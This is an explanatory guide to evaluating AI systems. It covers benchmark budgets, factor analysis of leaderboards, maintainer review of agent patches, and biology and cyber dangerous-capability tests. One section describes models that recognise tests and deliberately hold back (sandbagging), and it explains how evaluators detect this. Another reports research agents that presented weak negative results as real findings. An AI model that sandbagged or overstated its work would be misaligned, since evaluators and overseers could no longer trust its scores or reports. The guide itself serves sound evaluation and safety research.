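An evaluator can start by raising the token budget until the score levels off. One long run per attempt is enough, because the evaluator can record how many tokens each attempt had used when it succeeded, then calculate the score for smaller budgets. This calculation is less reliable if the harness shows the agent how many tokens remain, as Epoch AI's does, since an agent with a smaller budget might work differently.

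Suppose an evaluator gives an agent five attempts at each of 100 coding tasks, or 500 attempts in total. Tokens cost $1 per million, and for simplicity, assume every failed attempt uses its whole token budget.

| Budget per attempt | Successful attempts | Score | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M tokens | 20 | 4.0% | $24.75 |
| 2M | 90 | 18.0% | $10.44 |
| 4M | 200 | 40.0% | $8.25 |
| 8M | 270 | 54.0% | $10.04 |
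| 16M | 289 | 57.8% | $15.48 |
| 32M | 290 | 58.0% | $27.04 |

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as level when the last doubling of the budget adds less than 1 point per tenfold increase:

growth at the limit = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

At 16 million tokens, the growth is 3.8 / 0.301, or about 12.6 points per tenfold increase, so the curve is still rising. At 32 million, it is 0.7, so the curve has levelled off. The rule needs many attempts, because with only 60, one late success would add 1.7 points to the score and put the growth at 5.5.

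AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* suggests choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success. In this example, that is 4 million tokens, at which the agent scores only 40%. A budget chosen this way is useful for judging whether the work is economical, but the resulting score can badly understate what the agent can do.

A score curve that levels off doesn't prove that the agent has reached its limit. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off apparently because it couldn't get any further, while Claude Mythos Preview did so after completing most of the steps. A poor harness can also flatten the curve, so the evaluator should compare at least two, including the one the developer recommends. The evaluator should choose between them on separate tasks, because picking the best of many harnesses on the test itself would inflate the score.

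Environment faults can distort that comparison, as they did in Starace's study, so the evaluator should fix them and rerun the affected attempts with every harness. Some failures will remain unexplained. Suppose that 12 of the 210 failures at the largest budget are refusals and 18 are crashes that the evaluator couldn't fix. If all 30 attempts would otherwise have succeeded, the score would be 64% instead of 58%. The evaluator can report 58%, with up to 6 points unresolved, and list the harness and limits used. Anthropic's finding that most crashed attempts would have failed anyway suggests that the true score is closer to 58% than to 64%.

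The payment company doesn't need to know how high the agent's score would go with a larger budget, because it decided to spend no more than $5 per task. At these prices, $5 buys 5 million tokens, and with that many this agent solves between 40% and 54% of the tasks. Passing 60% with a larger budget wouldn't meet the company's claim. The company should test each agent in the harness it would actually use, and take the most care with the small open-weight model, because faults in the company's own hosting could lower that model's score.

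### Systems that recognise a test or hold back

All of these checks assume that the system is trying to succeed. A system might instead recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and deliberately do worse (sandbagging). Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. This shows that training can make a model much more likely to recognise tests, but the rate comes from one run and can't be applied to other models or benchmarks.

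A model that recognises a test may still try just as hard, or harder. A low score from a model that often recognises tests is therefore a reason to investigate whether it held back. Researchers often look for this awareness in what a model writes while reasoning, which can miss a model that recognises the test without mentioning it, so a low rate of awareness doesn't prove that the model did its best.

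An evaluator can compare repeated attempts at the same task to see whether the model fails more often when it mentions being tested. If it does, it may be holding back. Comparing attempts at different tasks would be misleading, because an artificial or impossible task may cause both the remark and the failure. A stronger check is to change the details that make a task look like a test, without changing its difficulty, and see whether the success rate changes.

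If a strong model fails a task that a weaker one can do, that alone is weak evidence of a problem with the test conditions, because the strong model may just be inconsistent. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set, even though they did better overall.

Outside evaluators may also need information from the developer. When METR assessed the risks of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used the model's test results and reasoning traces, and it relied on OpenAI's statements about the model's expected capabilities, the pressures in its training and how to elicit its best performance. A developer can know things about training that outsiders never see, but it has an interest in the result, so its statements can't replace the evaluator's own checks.

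## Check what the scores predict

An evaluator who has ruled out faulty tasks, copied answers and bad test conditions knows how well a system does on a test, but the payment company wants to know how many of an agent's patches its reviewers will merge. To learn whether scores predict such outcomes, evaluators compare them with results from outside the benchmark. Scores on other benchmarks are the easiest to collect. Results from real work are harder to collect but closer to what a customer or regulator cares about.

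### One factor behind many scores

Systems that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Factor analysis describes this pattern by splitting each score into a few hidden quantities that several benchmarks share, called factors, and a remainder that belongs to one benchmark alone. With one factor *f*, and with everything rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the model for benchmark *j* is

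score on benchmark j = λⱼ f + eⱼ

The loading λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor. The remainder eⱼ contains random error and anything peculiar to that benchmark. The correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so a maths test with a loading of 0.9 and a history test with a loading of 0.8 would correlate at 0.72. The analyst estimates the loadings from the correlations, and adds more factors if one factor doesn't reproduce the correlations well.

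A general factor is one with high loadings on nearly every benchmark. A strong general factor makes it hard for benchmark builders to show that a new test adds anything. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that if two maths benchmarks correlate no more strongly with each other than with a geography quiz, we have no discriminant evidence that they measure mathematics in particular.

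A new test may also measure very little that existing benchmarks don't. Suppose a new bookkeeping test correlates at 0.9 with the average of all existing benchmarks. The average then accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in bookkeeping scores. If random error accounts for another 10%, only 9% can reflect anything specific to bookkeeping, and detecting an effect that small requires testing many systems.

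### Do tests of paid work measure something of their own?

Leaderboards now include economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or jobs that take many steps with tools. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether four of them measure anything that other benchmarks miss. The four are GDPval, which compares models' work on professional tasks; Terminal-Bench v2.1; and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, which test agents that deal with simulated customers. The data, taken from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard on 6 July 2026, cover 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The main tests use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

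Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Zhu used parallel analysis, which compares the data with random data of the same size, to decide how many factors the data support. Each dimension of the data has an eigenvalue, the amount of variation it captures, and for 12 standardised benchmarks the eigenvalues add up to 12. The first was 9.53, above the threshold of 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis supported only one factor.

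Zhu fitted a model with three factors to measure how dominant this factor was, because a one-factor model attributes all the shared variation to its only factor by definition. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. AI models' scores on it rose with release date, which explained about half of the variation in those scores (R² = 0.505). Newer AI models tend to be better at everything, so two unrelated skills can look like one if both improve over time. Removing the linear effect of release date from every benchmark cut the first factor's share to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so the data don't show how much of the general factor is a time trend.

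After this adjustment, parallel analysis still kept only one factor. By the rule Zhu set before the analysis, this meant the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own. In the three-factor model, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises false answers, loaded on it at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks, so it is hard to call any of the three factors purely economic.

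A second test asked whether the other benchmarks could predict the economic ones. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining 11 in two ways. One prediction used only the average of the 11 scores, and the other used three factors estimated from them. The statistical model learned from four-fifths of the configurations and predicted the remaining fifth, and Zhu re-estimated the factors each time so that no information about the hidden scores leaked in. The result is a difference in mean squared error, the average of the squared prediction errors:

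gain = error using the average − error using three factors

The average alone explained about 77% of the variation in the hidden economic scores. The three factors raised this to about 81%, a gain of 3.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.5). Among individual benchmarks, the gain was clear for GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 and τ³-Banking, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

These figures come from ridge regression, a method that fits a weighted sum and keeps the weights small. Another linear method gave almost the same gain, but with two methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the average, by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu favors ridge regression because it made the smallest errors with both sets of predictors, and tree methods may need more than 96 configurations. But the original plan hadn't specified a method, so the gain is best treated as a small effect that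 appears under linear models.

### How both results can hold

Two systems can both average half a standard deviation above the mean when one is very good with tools and ordinary at science questions, and the other has the opposite strengths. Their average predicts the same τ³-Banking score for both. A model with separate factors for tool use and science would predict a higher score for the first system, and would probably be right.

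If only a few systems are so uneven, the second factor accounts for little of the total variation. Parallel analysis will then discard it, because with 96 configurations the second factor's eigenvalue must exceed 1.57 to be distinguishable from chance. The prediction test has no such threshold and compares two errors for the same configurations, so it can detect a small but consistent improvement.

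The two tests also answer somewhat different questions. Three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks too, by an average of 0.048, slightly more than for the economic ones. This is evidence that the whole set of benchmarks measures more than one thing, not that the economic ones are distinctive. Zhu also hid only one economic benchmark at a time, leaving the other three among the predictors. Hiding all four at once would better test whether they contain information that academic benchmarks lack, but Zhu didn't do this.

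One overall index captures most of the differences between models on this leaderboard, but the separate scores are still worth reading. Comparing models released at about the same time keeps the general rise in scores from dominating the comparison. Leaderboard scores can't show whether any of the economic benchmarks predicts performance in actual jobs.

### Separating size from ability

Researchers often know how many parameters an open model has, and larger models tend to do better on most tests. Kearns used model size to examine what the general factor reflects, with data on 4,395 open models and 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Larger models scored higher on this factor, and size explained almost half of the differences in those scores. Kearns concludes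 that such factors are mostly proxies for size.

Removing the part of each score that size predicts lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the agreement, but a good deal remains.

Kearns then built a model in which size influences several abilities and the abilities determine the scores:

abilities = w × log(parameters) + other differences

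transformed scores = loadings × abilities + error

The transformation stretches differences near the floor and ceiling, where raw percentages change slowly. In the model with both the transformation and size, the largest factor's share fell to 41%, and the next two held 36% and 14%. The transformation accounts for nearly all of this change, since a version with the transformation but without size produced shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The full model gives an interpretable set of abilities, but it doesn't cleanly separate them from scale, because the three largest factors still rose with size.

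To test whether these abilities predict new results, Kearns held out one group of tasks at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted a regression from the abilities to the lowest 80% of the held-out scores and used it to predict the top 20%. The average squared error on the top scores was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that doesn't separate out measurement error and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The new method beat the existing one on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the average advantage came from one group, Temporal Sequences. This is therefore weak evidence that the new method predicts better. Both methods did much better on average than size alone, which suggests that scores on related tasks are more useful than a parameter count.

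### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

In March 2026, METR published a direct comparison between a benchmark and real work. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. These three open-source projects supplied 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of mid-2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis covers the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, which total 265 when METR's counts for each model are added together.

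The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted it or requested changes. They didn't know which patches came from AI agents, although they may sometimes have guessed. METR told them the patches had passed automated tests, because the projects' usual checking tools were not available for such old versions of the code. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any.

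Reviewers can disagree about a good patch, so METR included a control. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68% of them, though on average they rated these patches as 90% of the way to being ready. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the rate for human patches:

adjusted rate = model's acceptance rate / 0.68

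If maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. On average, the automated scores were 24.2 points higher than the adjusted rates, with a standard error of 2.7.

Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The five models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks on average, so the maintainers accepted patches for about 21% of the tasks, or roughly 37% of the patches that had passed. Dividing 37% by the control's acceptance rate of 68% gives an adjusted rate of 54%, which fits METR's summary that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches even after allowing for noise. The adjusted rate is imprecise because the control has only 47 patches. The 95% interval for the control's rate runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted rate anywhere from 46% to 67%. METR's own intervals don't include this uncertainty.

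Maintainers rejected patches mainly for three reasons: some didn't properly fix the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A team could clean up the last kind fairly quickly. METR thinks better instructions might remove many of the problems. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a review. The results therefore show what happens when someone treats an agent's first passing patch as finished work, not the limit of what the agents could do with feedback.

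METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the benchmark's tests. It checked patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. But the sample wasn't random, and it was too small to rule out an error rate as high as 19%. OpenAI's audit, published about two weeks earlier, had found that overly strict tests were common in the tasks its model struggled with. Maintainers might therefore have accepted more patches than METR counted, although METR's estimate hardly changed when it corrected for the error rate from its own check.

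### Whether the gap grows with newer models

The automated scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rates. The standard error was 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap between the two measures widened in Sphinx and pytest but apparently narrowed in scikit-learn. METR calls this only weak evidence that the gap is growing.

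Some growth in percentage points would happen even if newer agents' patches were just as acceptable as older ones. If the tests pass a share *s* of an agent's patches, and maintainers accept a share *a* of the passing ones, then

gap = s(1 − a)

With *a* fixed at 0.55, an agent that passes 32% of the tasks has a gap of 14 points, and one that passes 66% has a gap of 30 points. The widening gap could therefore come from rising scores alone, with no change in *a*. An evaluator should track *a* itself to find out whether the tests are becoming a worse guide.

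The same formula shows that this problem matters more as agents become more capable. A weak agent fails most of the tests, and patches that fail tests seldom get merged, so its low score already suggests that few of its patches would be merged. As scores rise, the merge rate depends more on how many of the passing patches get merged.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed from one model generation to the next, but didn't follow a steady trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing patches didn't work properly. With Claude Opus 4, many failures became working patches of poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality of the patches.

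METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Horizon judged by tests | Horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by test results and joint last by maintainers' judgments, which fits METR's finding that its code was much lower in quality than the Anthropic models'. The benchmark may therefore mislead readers about how models rank as well as about their level. But the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so these horizons are unstable, and METR considers only the large overall difference between the columns reliable.

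### From written code to released software

A merged patch is only one step towards software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They studied three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that finish a task alone. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier.

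Autocomplete raised the number of commits (recorded sets of changes to code) by about 40%. Adding the first kind of agent brought the increase to about 140%, and adding the second brought it to 180%. The table shows the combined effect of all three tools on each stage of production.

| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
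| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, decide what to include and prepare the release. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with equal weights shows what this implies:

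output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *A* is the amount of work AI tools help to produce, and *H* is the human effort at the next stage. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity, and both quantities start at 1. If *H* stays the same, raising *A* to 2.8 increases output by only 24%, and no increase in *A* can raise output by more than 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but with any weights, extra code eventually stops helping unless the later stages speed up too.

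The number of new apps has grown in several large marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

None of these figures involves a benchmark score, so they don't show that any coding benchmark is invalid. A test could measure code-writing perfectly and still predict releases poorly. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools. Several checks, including a test with coding tools that don't use AI, support a causal interpretation, but they can't rule out every other difference between adopters and non-adopters.

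An earlier randomised trial by METR found a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness. In early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 19%, according to Demirer and colleagues, even though the best models then solved 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified. The trial involved early agents and developers who knew their projects very well, so it doesn't conflict with later gains among a much broader group.

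### Research that the original authors judge

AI research is another field where agents do well on tasks that a program can score. For example, they have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this success extends to a whole research project. The test used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

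The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had chosen directions similar to the authors' own. They then tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, rejected them, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the work, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

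A second attempt at one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness, failed in nearly all the same ways, so a poor harness is less likely to have caused the result. Two papers are still too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. The authors knew an AI system had written the papers they graded, and they may have preferred their own approach. They also had no competing human attempts to grade in the same way, so the study lacks a control like METR's original patches. The scores were low enough that a moderate bias probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

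Anonymous conference review would remove some of that bias and add a lot of noise. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. About half of the variation in review scores turned out to be subjective, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat. Noise of this kind limits how well any benchmark can appear to predict the outcome. In classical test theory,

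observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of outcome)

If half of the variation in review scores is noise, their reliability is 0.5, and even a benchmark that tracked research quality perfectly would correlate with them at only about 0.71. An evaluator who finds a weak correlation should therefore check how well two judges of the real work agree with each other before concluding that the benchmark is a poor one.

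### Reading a correlation between scores and work

Most comparisons of benchmark scores with real work cover very few systems. METR's covered five models. With only five, an observed correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be close or almost nonexistent. Reviewing more patches from the same five models would hardly narrow that interval. Zhu mentions a study by Wan and colleagues that compared benchmarks across ten models, where the same correlation would have an interval of about 0.62 to 0.98.

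The range of ability matters as well. A benchmark may predict real work well across all models because it separates very weak ones from very strong ones, and still be little use for choosing among the best. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter throughout, the correlation in a narrower group is

narrow correlation = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where *r* is the correlation among all systems and *u* is the spread of scores in the narrow group divided by the spread in the full group. With *r* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.46. The payment company's two frontier agents probably form such a narrow group, whereas the comparison with its small open-weight model covers a wider range.

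Progress over time can make a benchmark look more predictive than it is. If newer models score higher and also do better work, scores and quality of work will correlate even when the benchmark measures something irrelevant to the work. The best check is whether the benchmark still predicts differences among models released within a few months of each other, though that leaves even fewer systems to compare.

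A relationship found on weak systems may also change for stronger ones. Kearns fitted a regression to the lower scores and used it to predict the highest. On 13 of the 19 groups of tasks, the errors were smaller for the top fifth than for the lower scores. But on Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles about who is telling the truth, the average squared error rose from 0.48 to 4.84. An evaluator with data only on the weaker models would have had no warning. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the maintainers' acceptance rates in that study may be too low or too high for the agents a company can buy now. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their work with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

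The payment company therefore can't use METR's 54% to adjust its candidates' scores downward. The company's definition of success is also more lenient because it allows 15 minutes of corrections, so some patches that the maintainers rejected for style would pass. When the company tests the agents on its own old bugs, its reviewers should judge the patches without knowing which agent wrote them. Mixing in some patches that its developers wrote and merged at the time would show whether the reviewers are unusually strict.

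If the reviewers merged 42 of an agent's 60 patches, the merge rate would be 70%, with a 95% interval from about 58% to 82%. The company wants a rate of at least 60% and has decided not to buy on unclear evidence, so it would not buy on this result, because the interval extends slightly below 60%. At the same merge rate, a little over 80 tasks would be enough to put the whole interval above 60%.

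## Choose tests for decisions about dangerous capabilities

Developers and governments usually want evidence that a system lacks a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network, whereas a company buying a coding agent wants evidence that the agent can do something. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often start with a rule-out test, which is easy enough that any system with the capability should pass. If the system fails, they conclude that it probably lacks the capability. This works well for weak systems, but once systems pass, evaluators need a more expensive test that comes closer to the real harm.

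### What a pass and a failure are worth

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system has a dangerous capability. Capable systems pass a cheap test 95% of the time, and incapable ones pass it 30% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is capable after each result:

after a failure: (0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.01 / 0.57 ≈ 2%

after a pass: (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.19 / 0.43 ≈ 44%

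A system that fails the test almost certainly lacks the dangerous capability, because capable systems seldom fail. Many incapable systems also pass, so the odds that a passing system has the capability are close to even.

These values depend on the systems and on how well the evaluator runs the test. In the table, the starting probability stays at 20% while the pass rates vary.

| Test | Capable systems pass | Incapable systems pass | Probability after a failure | Probability after a pass |
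|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap test | 95% | 30% | 2% | 44% |
| Same test, once most incapable systems pass it | 95% | 90% | 11% | 21% |
| Same test, with poor elicitation | 60% | 30% | 12.5% | 33% |
| Costlier test, closer to the harm | 80% | 5% | 5% | 80% |

In the second row, systems have learned the test material without gaining the dangerous capability, so a pass leaves the probability that a system has the capability close to 20%. In the third row, some capable systems fail because they were prompted poorly or because they recognised the test and held back. The probability that a system has the capability despite failing is then six or seven times as high as in the first row.

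The chance that a system is capable despite failing a test also depends on the starting probability. For a much stronger system, the evaluator might start at 60%, and a failure on the original cheap test would then leave a 10% chance that the system is capable.

It still makes sense to run the cheap test first. With the original numbers, 57% of such systems would fail it, and the evaluator could stop there. If a system passes, the evaluator can run the more expensive test. If the two results are independent for systems of the same kind, a second pass raises the probability from 44% to 93%, and a failure lowers it to 14%. The results may not be independent if both tests reward the same textbook knowledge.

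### Biology, from question sets to a laboratory trial

The cheapest biology tests are multiple-choice questions that a program can mark. WMDP (Bio) has 1,273 questions on biological knowledge that correlates with the ability to help someone make a weapon. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted response models to 29 AI models' answers. They counted wrong answers as safe, so a model at the benchmark's ceiling would know none of the answers. They found no model near that ceiling, but this doesn't show whether the questions can still separate the most knowledgeable models, which are the ones that matter for this decision.

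Frontier models have also beaten experts on harder question sets about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, so developers have added tasks that experts must grade. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) covers knowledge questions, long virology tasks, probing by experts, and trials of whether people make better plans for acquiring a weapon with the model's help. This extra help is called uplift. Anthropic couldn't rule out uplift at the level its policy called ASL-3, so it released Opus 4 with the safeguards for that level.

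Expert grading comes closer to measuring the harm, but qualified experts are scarce. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's later decision about Claude Mythos 5.1, found that the decision depended mostly on probing by experts and non-experts. These tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With only three, the result depends heavily on which experts the developer asks. If a third of all qualified experts would judge a model's help to be dangerous, there is a 30% chance that none of three experts picked at random would.

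A trial in which people do the physical work can test what novices can achieve without relying on experts' opinions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks without technical guidance. Together, the tasks resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

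The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which 4 people in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 in the internet group (6.6%) achieved. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results leaned in favor of the AI group. More people in that group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they chose after the trial, they also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

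The trial was too small to answer its main question because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If AI access had no effect, a trial like this would correctly find nothing about 95% of the time. Someone who initially gave a doubling a 20% chance, and otherwise expected no effect, should therefore still give it about 14% after learning only that the result was not significant. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

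### What the trial says about later systems

Hong and colleagues' result is evidence against the models of that summer helping novices by a very large amount. Those models were mainly the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation, with GPT-5 arriving partway through. The result also shows that although models beat experts on question sets, they didn't improve novices' laboratory work by a correspondingly large amount. Passing those question sets is therefore weak evidence that a model would make novices dangerous. The Bayes example represents this weakness with its 30% pass rate for incapable systems.

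The trial can't rule out substantial help from later systems. Models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and a newer model may make fewer such mistakes. People may also have become better at using AI. Participants had four hours of training in using it, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with better tools built around the models.

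The trial also can't show that later systems are dangerous. Its upper limit of 2.62 applies to the models and people it tested, and a newer model could fall above or below it. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it provides no direct evidence about skilled teams trying to develop new weapons.

These trials are also slow. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. Waiting for a trial before every release would delay each model by months, so trials are more useful for interpreting the results of cheaper tests than for deciding whether to release a particular model.

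### Cyber evaluation, from short tasks to whole attacks

Cyber evaluators can automate much more of their testing because the target is a computer. In their short tasks, often called capture-the-flag challenges, a system must exploit a planted weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A system that can't solve these is unlikely to run a whole attack, but solving them doesn't show that a system can find a way through a network.

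Epoch AI distinguishes finding a vulnerability from exploiting it, and a test of one doesn't show whether a model can do the other. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by Claude Mythos Preview's ability to turn vulnerabilities into working components of an attack and then join those components. A test that covers only single steps would not show whether a model can join them.

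AISI's simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10.

Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, so those two results don't establish that the later version is better. They do show that both versions can complete the attack, though one success from each would have been enough to show that. Showing that a system can't complete it takes far more attempts. If a system failed all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval), and a much lower rate would be enough for an attacker who can retry.

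The average number of steps gives earlier warning than the number of completed attacks. In a simple model where every step has the same independent chance of success *q*, the chance of completing the attack is

P(complete) = q³²

When *q* is 90%, the system finishes 3% of the time. At 96.3% it finishes 30% of the time, and at 98.4% it finishes 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty, but the arithmetic shows how a modest gain in reliability can take a system from almost never finishing to finishing most of the time. An evaluator who recorded only whether systems finished would see little change until shortly before the test could no longer rule anything out.

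AISI's ranges are easier than real company networks because they have fewer machines, services and files to distract the AI system, and no security team watching for intruders and adapting its defences. Completing a range is therefore weak evidence that a system could successfully attack a well-defended company, though it is better evidence that it could attack one that seldom checks its security alarms.

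Failure on a range isn't conclusive either. The range offers one fixed network, while a real attacker can try hundreds and pick the weakest.

### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, the Critical level for cybersecurity covers systems that can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure software, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, then unreleased. It acted before it had finished its tests or classified the model as Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, added monitoring, and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model.

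OpenAI had classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical by the time it released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, but the Critical level also concerns unknown vulnerabilities, so even a perfect score can't establish that a model has reached that level. The benchmark also can't measure how much a stronger successor improves on Astra, because Astra already has the maximum score.

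OpenAI had two kinds of evidence that matched the definition more closely. It tested Astra on an internal benchmark of vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff of 30 April, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers. It also had experts work with the model on real software. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in these sessions Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits.

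An incapable system would almost never do this, so a success is close to proof that the capability exists. A failure would have proved much less, since even a capable system might find nothing in a particular browser in the time available. Expert-led testing is therefore better for confirming that a system has a dangerous capability, while cheap rule-out tests are better for showing that it doesn't. The version of Astra that OpenAI released to the public refuses advanced requests such as writing exploits.

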